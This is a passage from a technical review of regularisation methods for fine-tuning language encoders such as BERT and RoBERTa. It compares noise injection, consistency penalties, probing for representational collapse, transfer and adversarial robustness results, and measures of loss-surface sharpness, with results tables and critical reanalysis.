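| 0.5 | 0.125 | 86.03 | 92.77 | 84.48 | 91.92 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 86.51 | 93.02 | 83.44 | 92.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 85.78 | 92.43 | 82.27 | 91.12 |

On MNLI, α = 1.5 scores below the plain baseline of 83.8. But Aghajanyan and colleagues use λ = 0.7 for RTE, equivalent to α = 2.8, and they searched up to λ = 5 for GLUE, equivalent to α = 20. If R3F is nearly R-Drop, such strong penalties ought to hurt BERT-base on these tasks. RoBERTa-large may tolerate stronger penalties, or the two codebases may average their losses differently. Running both methods on one encoder over a range of weights would settle which explanation is right.

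In an ablation of R-Drop, again on German-to-English translation, Liang and colleagues kept the two dropout passes and both task losses but removed the KL term. The BLEU score was 34.93, against 34.64 for plain training and 37.25 for full R-Drop, so removing the term eliminated nearly nine-tenths of the gain. Doubling the batch size without R-Drop also gave 34.93. In this setting, at least, the benefit comes from making the two dropout passes agree, and processing more examples per step adds little. The model was again a small one trained from scratch, with a dropout rate of 0.3, so its two passes differed from each other more than BERT's usually do.

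Yuan and colleagues combined R-Drop with HyPe by adding noise of 0.00001 to both passes with no dropout. If no dropout of any kind remained, the two passes were almost identical and the KL term was practically zero, so the benefit of R-Drop should have vanished. But the average score was higher than with ordinary R-Drop, at 80.85 compared with 80.60 for BERT and 84.88 compared with 84.47 for RoBERTa.

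If switching dropout off helps about as much as R-Drop does, the BERT result is easy to explain, because HyPe alone averaged 80.75. That explanation is less convincing for RoBERTa, where the combination averaged 1.61 points (about 2.2 standard errors) more than the 83.27 for HyPe with Gaussian noise. Part of this difference may come from searching over three penalty weights as well as the learning rate. Some dropout may also have remained. In their main text, Yuan and colleagues describe the HyPe setting as no dropout "on hidden representations", which would allow dropout on the attention weights and so still give the penalty two different passes to compare.

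### Which layers to perturb

Hua and colleagues injected LNSR's noise at different layers of BERT and found gains at every position, usually larger ones at the lower layers. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite for HyPe, again with BERT-large:

| Layers that receive noise | STS-B | CoLA | MRPC | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 6 | 90.57 | 62.76 | 91.16 | 73.65 | 79.54 |
| Lowest 12 | 90.20 | 65.04 | 91.63 | 72.80 | 79.92 |
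| Highest 6 | 90.25 | 64.37 | 91.36 | 73.65 | 79.91 |
| Highest 12 | 90.27 | 64.36 | 91.53 | 74.73 | 80.22 |
| All 24 | 90.37 | 66.26 | 91.14 | 74.37 | 80.54 |

Hua and colleagues give a clear explanation for the LNSR result. The penalty covers every layer from the injection point upwards, so it trains the whole encoder when noise is added at the bottom, but only the top few layers when noise is added at layer 20. HyPe has no such penalty, and its advantage for the higher layers is small, at 0.30 points for 12 layers and 0.37 for six. Both differences are well within one standard error of about 0.6, so HyPe's conflict with the LNSR result may be due to chance.

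Yuan and colleagues also tried adding noise inside each layer, after self-attention. This averaged 79.88 alone and 80.21 combined with the usual noise between layers.

With the six noise settings in the earlier table, this makes twelve variants of HyPe on BERT-large, all apparently without dropout on the hidden states. They differ in σ, in the shape of the noise and in where it is added. Their averages have a mean of 80.10 and a standard deviation of 0.28. With three seeds per task, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.4, so there is no sign that any of these choices matters. The run with both noise and dropout, at 79.92, lies in the same range. Plain fine-tuning is lower, at 79.15, but that average rests on only three runs per task and is uncertain by about 0.44 points, so a baseline that came out low by chance could account for a good part of HyPe's gain on BERT.

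### Noise size and dataset size

LNSR's noise is much larger than HyPe's, and its scale seems to matter more. Hua and colleagues tested four mix ratios for the in-manifold version with RoBERTa-large, again with 25 seeds. The tasks below are ordered from the smallest training set to the largest.

| Mix ratio | RTE | MRPC, accuracy | STS-B | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.99 ± 2.96 | 88.51 ± 0.90 | 91.99 ± 0.40 | 65.27 ± 1.95 |
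| 0.10 | 82.10 ± 0.79 | 88.89 ± 0.67 | 91.93 ± 0.30 | 65.03 ± 1.24 |
| 0.12 | 81.26 ± 1.30 | 88.64 ± 0.70 | 92.07 ± 0.18 | 65.13 ± 1.24 |
| 0.15 | 80.88 ± 1.60 | 88.58 ± 0.63 | 92.00 ± 0.18 | 65.63 ± 1.16 |
| 0.20 | 81.51 ± 1.58 | 88.17 ± 1.80 | 92.09 ± 0.19 | 65.99 ± 1.46 |

Hua and colleagues conclude that smaller datasets need smaller noise. The two smallest tasks do best at 0.10 and the two largest at 0.20. On each task, the results at these two settings differ by about two standard errors. They group MRPC with the larger datasets that benefit from more noise, but its accuracy falls with each increase in noise. Grouping it with the smaller datasets fits their conclusion better.

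They also warn that large ratios can make training on RTE unstable or even cause it to collapse. In the table, the standard deviation on RTE doubles to 1.58 as the ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.20, but it is still well below that of plain fine-tuning.

The pattern runs against the usual advice that small datasets need stronger regularisation. To leading order, doubling the noise has the same effect as quadrupling the penalty, so the finding amounts to a weaker penalty for smaller datasets. Training length may be the reason. Three epochs on RTE last only a few hundred steps, and a heavy penalty makes it harder for the model to fit the labels in that time. The four tasks also differ in many ways besides size, so a proper test would cut one dataset, such as CoLA, to several sizes and repeat the search on each.

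### Control runs that would separate the explanations

Five missing runs would largely show whether the gain comes from the noise, the consistency penalty or dropout. Each requires only a small change to existing code, and its expected result differs depending on the source of the gain.

| Run | If the added noise produces the gain | If dropout produces it |
|---|---|---|
| HyPe with σ = 0 and dropout off | Score falls to the plain baseline | Score stays at HyPe's level |
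| R3F with σ = 0 and dropout on | Falls to the plain baseline | Stays at R3F's level |
| R3F with noise, and one dropout mask for both passes | Stays at R3F's level | Falls to the plain baseline |
| LNSR with no noise and separate masks | Falls to the plain baseline | Stays at LNSR's level |
| LNSR with noise, and one mask for both passes | Stays at LNSR's level | Falls to the plain baseline |

Sharing a mask is better than switching dropout off, because it keeps dropout's ordinary effect on the task loss and removes only its contribution to the penalty. In the R3F run with a shared mask, σ could then increase in steps from 0.00001 until the noise disturbs the embeddings as much as dropout does. If the gain returned at some larger σ, Gaussian noise could replace dropout in the penalty, and the published σ would have been far too small. These runs need 32-bit precision, at least for the embeddings,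 or rounding will remove part of the noise when σ is small.

A comparison of the task loss with the penalty should use noise of the same length at the same layer in both versions. The search over penalty weights should include values small enough to match the task loss. Another version could average the task loss over the noise and its negative, which cancels the large random gradient term described earlier. If that version performed as well as LNSR, erratic gradients would explain why noise works less well in the task loss.

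The plain baseline in all of these comparisons needs bias correction, enough training steps and more than three seeds. With the spread Yuan and colleagues found for BERT-large, using 25 seeds instead of three would reduce the standard error of a difference in the four-task average from 0.6 points to about 0.2, enough to detect an effect of the size HyPe reports.

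## Tests of what the fine-tuned representations retain and withstand

A high score on the training task does not prove that a model has good representations, because its vectors may be useless for anything else. Papers on noise call a representation "robust" in three senses:

- it retains general features from pretraining;
- it supports good predictions on text from other sources or in other languages;
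- it changes little when the input changes.

These properties can come apart. A model whose hidden states ignored the input altogether would be perfectly stable, but it would retain nothing.

### Probing for lost features

Aghajanyan and colleagues define representational collapse as the degradation of a pretrained model's generalisable representations during fine-tuning. They measure it with linear probes. The distance between old and new vectors is a poor measure because adding the same constant to every vector moves them all without losing information. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes a linear probe as logits = Wh + b, where h is a representation. Training changes only W and b and leaves the encoder frozen, so the probe can use only what h already contains.

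Aghajanyan and colleagues ran three experiments:

1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it, and trained a new linear layer for each of six other GLUE tasks.
2. They fine-tuned a model on SST-2, QNLI, QQP and RTE in turn, and probed for SST-2 after each stage.
3. They repeated the same sequence of four tasks three times and compared the probe scores from cycle to cycle.

In the first experiment, either R3F or R4F had the best score on every task, and standard fine-tuning had the worst. In the second, the SST-2 probe got worse with standard fine-tuning and changed much less with R3F and R4F. In the third, R4F retained more than Standard++, the stronger baseline.

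Only the first experiment isolates what the model retains from pretraining. In the second, and in the later cycles of the third, the model has already been fine-tuned on the probed task. Taking the better of two variants on each task also favours the new methods. Aghajanyan and colleagues present the results in charts without a table of scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

Yuan and colleagues attached a separate probe to every layer of RoBERTa-large after fine-tuning it on SST-2, and trained the probes on MRPC, STS-B, RTE and CoLA. HyPe made no clear difference in the lower layers but improved the probes' scores in the upper ones, where one would expect an effect because fine-tuning changes those layers most. They did not plot the pretrained model for comparison, so it is unclear how much plain fine-tuning had lost.

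### What a low probe score means

Suppose a representation has two entries. The first is 1 or −1 depending on sentiment, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on whether the sentence is grammatical. Fine-tuning on sentiment could then lower the score of a grammar probe in several ways:

- The second entry becomes 0 for every sentence. The information is gone.
- The second entry shrinks to 0.01 or −0.01. The information is all there, but the probe needs a weight 100 times as large to use it.
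- The second entry becomes the product of the two original entries. A small nonlinear network could still recover the grammar label, but a linear probe can't.

Yuan and colleagues may have trained their probes too briefly to make use of a shrunken entry. They trained for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, which is about 470 steps on RTE. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so a probe weight could grow only to about 0.5. A better score may therefore mean that HyPe left the features larger or easier to fit, rather than that it kept them from being lost.

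Probes also need retraining whenever the model changes. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the accuracy of probes fitted to a language model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, although the information remained fully recoverable. The same paper describes a training objective that removed information, so even newly trained probes lost accuracy, but the model still predicted text as well as before.

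Behaviour can also change long before the representations do. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped generating the patterns deleted from the fine-tuning data, but their hidden states continued to represent deleted and retained versions of a pattern alike for orders of magnitude more steps. According to their scaling laws, halving the learning rate doubles the time until the behaviour disappears but quadruples the time until the representations degrade. They found a similar delay in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

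Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss of features to random noise in the weight updates, which accumulates over training. Noise in the task loss makes the updates more erratic, so enough of it might speed up the loss of features, contrary to the idea that noise protects them. Luo and colleagues did not test this, but they found that a penalty pulling the weights towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the loss of features.

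### Penalising the change directly

Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, compare the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one. Their method, REPINA, adds this penalty to the task loss:

λ · min_φ Σ ‖ f_pre(x) − φ(f_fin(x)) ‖²,

where f_pre(x) and f_fin(x) are the pretrained and fine-tuned representations of the same text, and the sum runs over the training examples. The function φ tries to reconstruct the old vector from the new one. In the strict version φ does nothing, so any movement adds to the penalty. In the looser version φ is a small neural network, which can undo harmless changes. For example, if fine-tuning moves a vector from (0.5, −1.0) to (0.6, −1.2), the strict penalty is 0.05. A φ that divides by 1.2 recovers the old vector exactly and brings the penalty to zero.

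R3F's penalty, by contrast, contains no reference to the pretrained model.

Razdaibiedina and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on each of eight tasks, then trained probes for the twelve other tasks in their collection. The table gives the average probe score and a measure of how widely the representations spread over their five main directions.

| Fine-tuning method | Probe score | Spread |
|---|---|---|
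| Plain, with bias correction | 39.4 | 396 |
| R3F | 38.5 | 397 |
| Noise on embeddings, task loss | 41.7 | 481 |
| Pull towards pretrained weights | 43.2 | 484 |
| Top layers re-initialised | 44.0 | 425 |
| REPINA, strict | 48.1 | 584 |
| REPINA, looser | 47.1 | 463 |

R3F did worse than plain fine-tuning on five of the eight starting tasks and better on three. The average difference of 0.9 points is smaller than its standard error of about 1.4, which suggests that R3F made no difference. Both versions of REPINA beat plain fine-tuning on all eight.

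Part of REPINA's advantage follows from its design, because a model that changes very little during fine-tuning must keep its features. But REPINA also did better than plain fine-tuning on the training tasks, by about two points on GLUE.

The R3F result conflicts with the original probing experiments, which had a different set-up. Aghajanyan and colleagues used RoBERTa and full datasets, while Razdaibiedina and colleagues used BERT, at most 10,000 examples for the larger tasks and one learning rate for every method. Some of their runs also seem to have gone badly. On SciTail, plain fine-tuning averaged only 71.6% even after they removed failed runs, compared with about 94% for most other methods. Without the SciTail models, probes on R3F models score 0.3 points lower than probes on plainly fine-tuned models, and probes on models trained with noise in the task loss score 1.1 points higher.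 Neither difference supports the claim that noise prevents collapse. REPINA's strict version still scores 8.7 points higher than plain fine-tuning.

### The geometry of the hidden states

Measuring the spread in the table requires no extra task, but the result is easy to misread. The spread is the geometric mean of the five largest eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between representations, so doubling the length of every vector quadruples the spread without adding information. It is also inconsistent with the probe scores. When the spread is calculated from the ten largest eigenvalues instead of five, the looser version of REPINA scores 91 and plain fine-tuning 92, although their probe scores differ by nearly eight points.

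Yuan and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of every pair of tokens in a text. High similarity means that the vectors lie in a narrow cone. HyPe lowered this similarity in the top layers, and they offer this as a reason for HyPe's better scores. But on CoLA, HyPe with Gaussian noise scored higher than HyPe with uniform noise, despite having higher similarity in the last layer.

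Cosine similarity also changes when the same vector is added to every representation. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0, and adding (3, 3) to both raises it to 0.96 with no loss of information. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures similarity both before and after subtracting the mean. Yuan and colleagues' formula does not subtract the mean.

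Liu and colleagues also tested whether the geometry predicts how well a model learns later tasks. They took generative models of about a billion parameters through general, mathematics, coding and safety training. In one model family, a measure of how many directions the hidden states use fell from 0.74 to 0.58, and the score on a new task after brief further training fell from 71.0 to 60.7. Both fell at every stage, so the five checkpoints do not show whether one decline caused the other. None of their remedies added noise to representations.

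### Transfer to other datasets and languages

Hua and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SQuAD and tested it on six other question-answering datasets from the MRQA 2019 benchmark. The scores are mean F1 over five seeds.

| Test set | Source | Plain | SMART | LNSR | In-manifold LNSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 94.26 | 94.39 | 94.43 | 94.56 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 57.63 | 58.49 | 58.79 | 58.13 |
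| RelationExtraction | Wikipedia | 88.02 | 88.10 | 88.23 | 88.26 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | 61.83 | 62.31 | 61.99 | 62.42 |
| RACE | School exams | 52.48 | 53.34 | 52.95 | 52.82 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 51.86 | 53.98 | 52.90 | 53.64 |
| BioASQ | Biomedicine | 65.58 | 65.26 | 66.40 | 67.01 |

Both versions of LNSR beat plain fine-tuning on all six new datasets. The gains average 0.64 and 0.81 points, compared with 0.17 and 0.30 on SQuAD itself. This is the best evidence that adding noise to representations helps a model on unfamiliar text, though the effect is small and varies between seeds. On TextbookQA, for example, the best plain run scored 55.33, higher than the best run with ordinary LNSR. Each version beats SMART on only three of the six new datasets, although Hua and colleagues write that their methods beat it on most datasets.

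Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 5,000 examples from either MNLI or SNLI and tested it on other datasets. They merged the labels into two classes, entailment and everything else, and counted duplicate questions in QQP as entailment. These are HyPe's gains over plain fine-tuning:

| Test set | From MNLI, Gaussian | From MNLI, uniform | From SNLI, Gaussian | From SNLI, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
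| MNLI, matched | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| SNLI | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| SciTail | 1.36 | 0.40 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| QQP | 0.38 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| SICK | −0.54 | −1.14 | 1.35 | 2.56 |

Models trained on SNLI gained about twice as much on the other datasets as on SNLI. Models trained on MNLI gained an average of 0.46 points on the other datasets with Gaussian noise, about the same as on MNLI, and lost slightly with uniform noise. That loss comes from SICK, another entailment dataset, where the score fell by 1.14 points. SICK's development set has only 495 sentence pairs, so the drop amounts to five or six pairs and is within sampling error. The largest gain in the table is also on SICK and deserves similar caution.

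Aghajanyan and colleagues tested transfer between languages on XNLI, an entailment benchmark in 15 languages. They expected staying close to the pretrained representations to matter especially here, since a model that drifts from them might lose its ability in other languages. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, without any training examples in the target language. Average accuracy over five runs was 80.9% for plain fine-tuning, 81.2% for R3F and 81.4% for R4F.

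The scores by language do not bear this out. R3F gained 0.3 points in English and an average of 0.4 in the other 14 languages, and R4F gained 0.5 in both. The gap between English and the rest therefore hardly changed, as one would expect if the methods simply made the model slightly better at entailment. Swahili, one of the two weakest languages, fell from 73.9% to 72.6% with R3F and 72.7% with R4F. (The paper credits both methods with gains in 14 languages, but only R4F has them. R3F gained in 11.)

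Penalising representation change directly has a similar effect on transfer. Razdaibiedina and colleagues trained on 200 examples per class from one dataset, such as SST-2, and tested on a related one, such as IMDB film reviews. In four such pairings, the strict version of REPINA, their penalty method, gained 0.4 to 1.1 points on the new dataset.

### How a disturbance travels through the layers

Hua and colleagues measured stability inside the network by adding noise at one layer and dividing the length of the resulting change at each later layer by the length of the clean vector. Noise becomes erratic in the upper layers of RoBERTa, whereas an earlier study found that it faded steadily all the way up VGG-19, an image network.

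They then compared several RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MRPC. Those with smaller disturbances in the upper layers tended to be more accurate. This correlation helped motivate LNSR, but it comes from a few models on one task, and the stability may be a result of learning the task well rather than a cause.

Stability can also improve while the model becomes less accurate. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) fine-tuned the last four layers of a trained model on pairs of clean and misspelled text. The model's measured response to noise improved, but its accuracy on downstream tasks fell to nearly 0%.

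### Adversarial text

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a harder test of stability by applying 14 kinds of attack to five GLUE tasks, including typos, synonyms, paraphrases and irrelevant added text. They kept automatically altered examples only if these fooled BERT, RoBERTa and a RoBERTa ensemble, and if at least four of five human annotators still chose the original label. About 90% of the altered examples failed these checks.

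Yuan and colleagues report the following accuracies for BERT-large on this benchmark:

| Task | Random guessing | Plain | HyPe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50 | 33.03 | 34.45 |
| MNLI, matched | 33.3 | 28.72 | 32.51 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 33.3 | 27.05 | 27.78 |
| RTE | 50 | 40.46 | 48.56 |
| QNLI | 50 | 39.77 | 47.97 |
| QQP | 50 | 37.91 | 40.17 |

HyPe has the highest score in every row, but all its scores are below chance. Scores can fall below chance because the examples were chosen to fool models like BERT. Any change that makes a model's errors less like BERT's will therefore raise its score towards chance, even if the model is no better at interpreting the altered text.

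A more serious problem is that the plain and HyPe scores probably come from different examples, in which case the table is no evidence that HyPe helps. The plain scores match, to the last digit, those that Wang and colleagues published for BERT-large on the hidden test set, so Yuan and colleagues seem to have copied them. The HyPe scores are averages of three runs, but three runs on the 422 QQP test examples cannot average 40.17%. The nearest possible values are 40.13% and 40.21%. The benchmark's public development sets have 78 examples for QQP and 81 for RTE, and three runs on these would give HyPe's 40.17% on QQP with 94 correct answers in total and its 48.56% on RTE with 118.

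In their own comparison of adversarial training methods, Wang and colleagues used the same test set throughout. SMART lowered BERT's average from 33.68 to 30.29 but raised RoBERTa's from 50.21 to 53.71. RoBERTa's gain came entirely from a 25-point rise on RTE, as its average on the other four tasks fell by about two points. FreeLB raised RoBERTa's average by only 0.26. DeBERTa scored 60.86 with ordinary fine-tuning, so the choice of encoder mattered more than either method.

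The results by type of attack are more informative:

| Attack | BERT | BERT with SMART | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms with similar embeddings | 42.02 | 45.17 | 56.54 | 62.93 |
| Typos | 31.96 | 31.04 | 57.19 | 58.03 |
| Distracting text | 24.16 | 16.62 | 41.89 | 40.13 |

SMART trains the model to tolerate small changes in the embeddings, and it helped both encoders when the attack replaced a word with one that had a nearby embedding. It did little against typos, and both encoders did worse when the attack added distracting text.

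### Why vector noise differs from a change of words

One reason is that swapping a word for an unrelated one moves the embedding much farther than the noise does. If the entries of an embedding are about 0.05 in size, as assumed earlier, a vector of 1,024 entries has a length of 1.6, and two unrelated embeddings lie about 2.3 apart. That distance is some 7,000 times the length of R3F's noise (about 0.0003) and 28 times the length of LNSR's (about 0.08). A function that is flat over the length of the noise can still change sharply within the distance of a word swap.

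The direction of a perturbation also matters. Suppose the output depends on only one of the 1,024 directions, with a slope of 1. LNSR's noise spreads over all of them, so it typically shifts the output by 0.08/√1,024 = 0.0025. A word swap along the sensitive direction would shift the output by 2.3, about 900 times as much. In-manifold noise is closer to a real substitution, but Hua and colleagues tested it on new domains, not on altered words.

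Other attacks change the token sequence. Misspelling "foolish" as "fo01ish" makes the tokenizer split the word differently, which can change the position of every later token. Adding noise to the original embeddings does not reproduce this. Some small edits, such as adding "not" to a sentence, should also change a sentiment model's prediction, so a stable prediction can be wrong.

Images are a more favourable case because the noise in training can closely resemble the corruption at test time. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) trained image classifiers on alternating epochs of clean and noisy pixels, and the classifiers improved on clean, corrupted and unfamiliar images.

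The nearest equivalent for language is training on corrupted text. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* also tests this, by adding character errors to some instruction-tuning prompts and keeping the correct answers as targets. Accuracy on clean text stayed within a point of the baseline, and accuracy on misspelled text improved. On AG News, a topic-classification task, the gain was modest until errors were frequent enough to change the model's answers.

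## Measurements of sharpness in fine-tuned language models

One argument for adding noise is that it helps by leading training to flat minima. Testing this requires perturbing a trained model's weights and measuring how much the training loss rises, because test scores and probes don't measure flatness. Researchers have done this with fine-tuned language models, and the cleanest comparison, between models that differ only in their random seeds, found no advantage for flatter ones.

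### What the measures capture and what they cost

Average-case sharpness is the mean rise in the loss when random noise δ disturbs the weights:

S_avg = E[L(w + δ)] − L(w).

For small Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ, this is the penalty derived earlier, ½ρ² times the Hessian trace. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise within a distance ρ:

S_max = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

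At a minimum of the loss, worst-case sharpness is about ½ρ² times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Away from a minimum, it depends mainly on the gradient. In the flat valley from the first section, where the loss is 0.10 + 0.5(*w* − 2)², worst-case sharpness with ρ = 0.1 is 0.005 at *w* = 2 and 0.035 at *w* = 2.3, although the curvature is the same at both points. Average-case sharpness is 0.005 at both. A three-epoch fine-tuning run may well stop before the gradient vanishes, and worst-case sharpness then partly measures how incomplete the training is.

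Adaptive versions scale each weight's disturbance to the size of that weight, which answers the rescaling objection. In the earlier network with weights a and b, multiplying each diagonal entry of the Hessian by the square of the corresponding weight gives a trace of 2 for both settings, instead of 2 and 100.01.

A classifier's confidence still distorts the adaptive measures. Once the classifier fits its training set, multiplying its last layer by a large constant lowers both the loss and the sharpness without changing any predictions. Logit normalisation removes this effect by dividing each example's logits by their standard deviation across the classes.

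*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) measured sharpness on 2,048 training examples in eight batches. The compute estimates below count a backward pass as two forward passes, and the first two rows use that paper's settings. The Hessian row assumes 100 random vectors per batch, and that multiplying the Hessian by each vector takes about as much compute as two gradients.

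| Measure | Work per batch | Total, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case | 100 random disturbances | About 800 |
| Worst-case | 20 steps of gradient ascent | About 480 |
| Hessian trace | 100 Hessian-vector products | About 4,800 |
| Relative flatness of the last layer | One closed formula | 8 |

Adaptive versions require the same compute as the measures they modify. Nobody computes the full Hessian, which for BERT-large would have about 10¹⁷ entries. Even the average-case measurement, at a single radius, takes about nine times the compute of a three-epoch run on RTE, though only about 6% of the compute of a three-epoch run on MNLI.

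### Fifty BERT models that differ only in their seeds

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the seeds for the task head and the data order. Andriushchenko and colleagues picked 50 of these models at random, measured their adaptive sharpness in several ways, and compared it with error on MNLI and HANS.

HANS is a set of sentence pairs built to catch models that match words instead of reading. The comparison used three kinds of pair in which the second sentence does not follow from the first:

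- lexical overlap, as in "The judge saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the judge";
- subsequence, as in "The lawyer near the judge slept" and "The judge slept";
- constituent, as in "If the judge slept, the lawyer left" and "The judge slept".

The comparison used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher error minus the share in which it has the lower error. If flatness helps, the correlation should be clearly positive. Each cell gives the range over three radii.

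| Adaptive sharpness | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, logits normalised | −0.09 to 0.05 | −0.09 | −0.14 to −0.13 | −0.21 to −0.17 |
| Worst-case, raw logits | −0.11 to 0.04 | −0.24 to −0.13 | −0.22 to −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.07 |
| Average-case, logits normalised | −0.37 to 0.01 | −0.48 to −0.29 | −0.28 to −0.27 | 0.05 to 0.24 |
| Average-case, raw logits | −0.34 to 0.04 | −0.58 to −0.16 | −0.39 to −0.09 | 0.05 to 0.16 |

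The paper highlights worst-case sharpness measured with each weight free to move by up to 0.05% of its size. The highest correlation between this sharpness and error is 0.04, which means that the sharper model had the higher error in 52% of pairs. The lowest is −0.58, which means that the sharper model had the lower error in 79% of pairs.

With 50 unrelated rankings, the standard error of this correlation is about 0.10, so the worst-case results on MNLI are indistinguishable from zero. At the two smaller radii, the average-case results are about 3.5 standard errors below zero, the opposite of the sign expected under the flatness hypothesis. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the negative correlations as weak, and they are small, but several are too large to attribute to chance.

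The models' MNLI scores are very close together, which weakens the test. At an accuracy of 84%, sampling alone gives each score a standard error of nearly 0.4 points on the 9,815 development examples. A ranking of models that differ by a few tenths of a point therefore mostly reflects noise, which could hide a modest benefit of flatness. Still, the average-case correlations show that the scores did contain a detectable pattern.

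Accuracy varied more on HANS than on MNLI, ranging from 5% to 55% on lexical overlap, so a benefit hidden by the narrow spread on MNLI could have shown up here. All the correlations on lexical overlap and subsequence are negative. The few positive correlations are on constituent pairs, occur only with average-case sharpness, and are at most 0.24.

The HANS results do not contradict PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply only to test data from the same source as the training data, because HANS comes from a different source. They do count against the popular idea that a flat minimum protects a model when the loss surface shifts. However, changing only the seed may produce small differences in sharpness, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from much larger differences.

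### Why the sign of the correlation changes

When fine-tuning settings differ, a model's sharpness often reflects its learning rate. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Nearly all were fine-tuned on the ImageNet photo collection, with varying learning rates and other settings. Correlations between sharpness and error ranged from −0.21 to 0.20 on ImageNet. On collections of sketches, artwork and difficult photographs, they were mostly negative, down to −0.67, so sharper models tended to have lower error. Small learning rates produced sharper models and also kept more of the pretrained features that work on unfamiliar images.

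This matters for noise methods because they also aim to preserve pretrained features. If the pattern for CLIP holds for text encoders, models that preserve more of these features may be sharper.

The definition of sharpness can also reverse the result. For 56 image transformers trained from scratch, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that average-case sharpness at the smallest radius had a correlation of 0.46 with ImageNet error when they normalised the logits, and −0.55 when they did not. The first correlation is among the better evidence for flatness in the paper, but the second means that flatter models tended to have higher error.

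They explain part of this with a linear model whose coefficients β are products of pairs of weights. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients and worst-case sharpness equals the largest one. For example, the solution (3, 0, 0) has an average-case sharpness of 3 and a worst-case sharpness of 3, while (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) has 4.5 and 1.5. The first solution is therefore flatter by the average-case measure and the second by the worst-case measure, and which one generalises better depends on whether the true coefficients are mostly zero. No measure can be right for every dataset, and nobody knows which suits a sentence-pair task.

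### Training for flatness directly

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) tests the idea by intervention. It seeks weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss, in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch.
2. Move the weights uphill to w + ρg/‖g‖, an approximation to the worst point within distance ρ.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Return to w and update it with this second gradient, using an ordinary optimizer such as Adam.

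The method is closely related to SMART, but it searches for adversarial perturbations to the weights instead of the embeddings. It needs two gradients per update, so it roughly doubles the compute.

The two one-weight minima from the first section, with second derivatives of 1 and 100, illustrate SAM's effect. At a distance of 0.001 from the minimum, the ordinary gradient is 0.001 for the flat minimum and 0.1 for the sharp one, so training can settle in either. With ρ = 0.05, SAM's gradient at the same distance is 0.051 for the flat minimum and 5.1 for the sharp one, which makes it much harder for training to stay in the sharp one.

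Bahri and colleagues reported in 2022 that SAM improves generalisation on language tasks. Na, Mehta and Strubell (2022), in *Train Flat, Then Compress*, built on that result and fine-tuned BERT-base with and without SAM. To check that SAM did its job, they searched for the largest rise in the loss within a box in a random subspace of the weights, and divided it by one plus the original loss. If the loss rose from 0.10 to 0.60, their measure would be 0.50/1.10, or 45 on its percentage scale. They found that SAM led to flatter minima. (The box has a minimum width whatever the size of the weights, so this measure is not fully immune to rescaling.)

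The table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds, on the hidden test sets for GLUE and the development set for SQuAD. In the pruned models, 40% to 90% of the weights are zero, depending on the task.

| Task | Adam | SAM | Adam, pruned | SAM, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 67.0 ± 1.4 | 65.5 ± 0.8 | 63.3 ± 2.8 | 65.0 ± 1.5 |
| MRPC, accuracy | 82.6 ± 1.4 | 82.9 ± 1.3 | 81.5 ± 1.3 | 83.6 ± 0.2 |
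| STS-B | 84.0 ± 0.4 | 84.7 ± 0.1 | 83.3 ± 0.3 | 84.1 ± 0.1 |
| CoLA | 53.3 ± 1.2 | 54.1 ± 1.3 | 47.7 ± 1.5 | 49.5 ± 2.0 |
| SST-2 | 93.2 ± 0.6 | 93.6 ± 0.1 | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 92.9 ± 0.5 |
| QNLI | 90.8 ± 0.2 | 90.8 ± 0.4 | 88.6 ± 0.3 | 89.4 ± 0.2 |
| QQP, accuracy | 89.1 ± 0.1 | 89.2 ± 0.2 | 83.0 ± 0.0 | 85.4 ± 0.1 |
| MNLI, matched | 84.6 ± 0.1 | 85.0 ± 0.1 | 82.3 ± 0.3 | 83.2 ± 0.2 |
| SQuAD, F1 | 88.5 ± 0.2 | 89.2 ± 0.1 | 86.9 ± 0.3 | 87.8 ± 0.2 |

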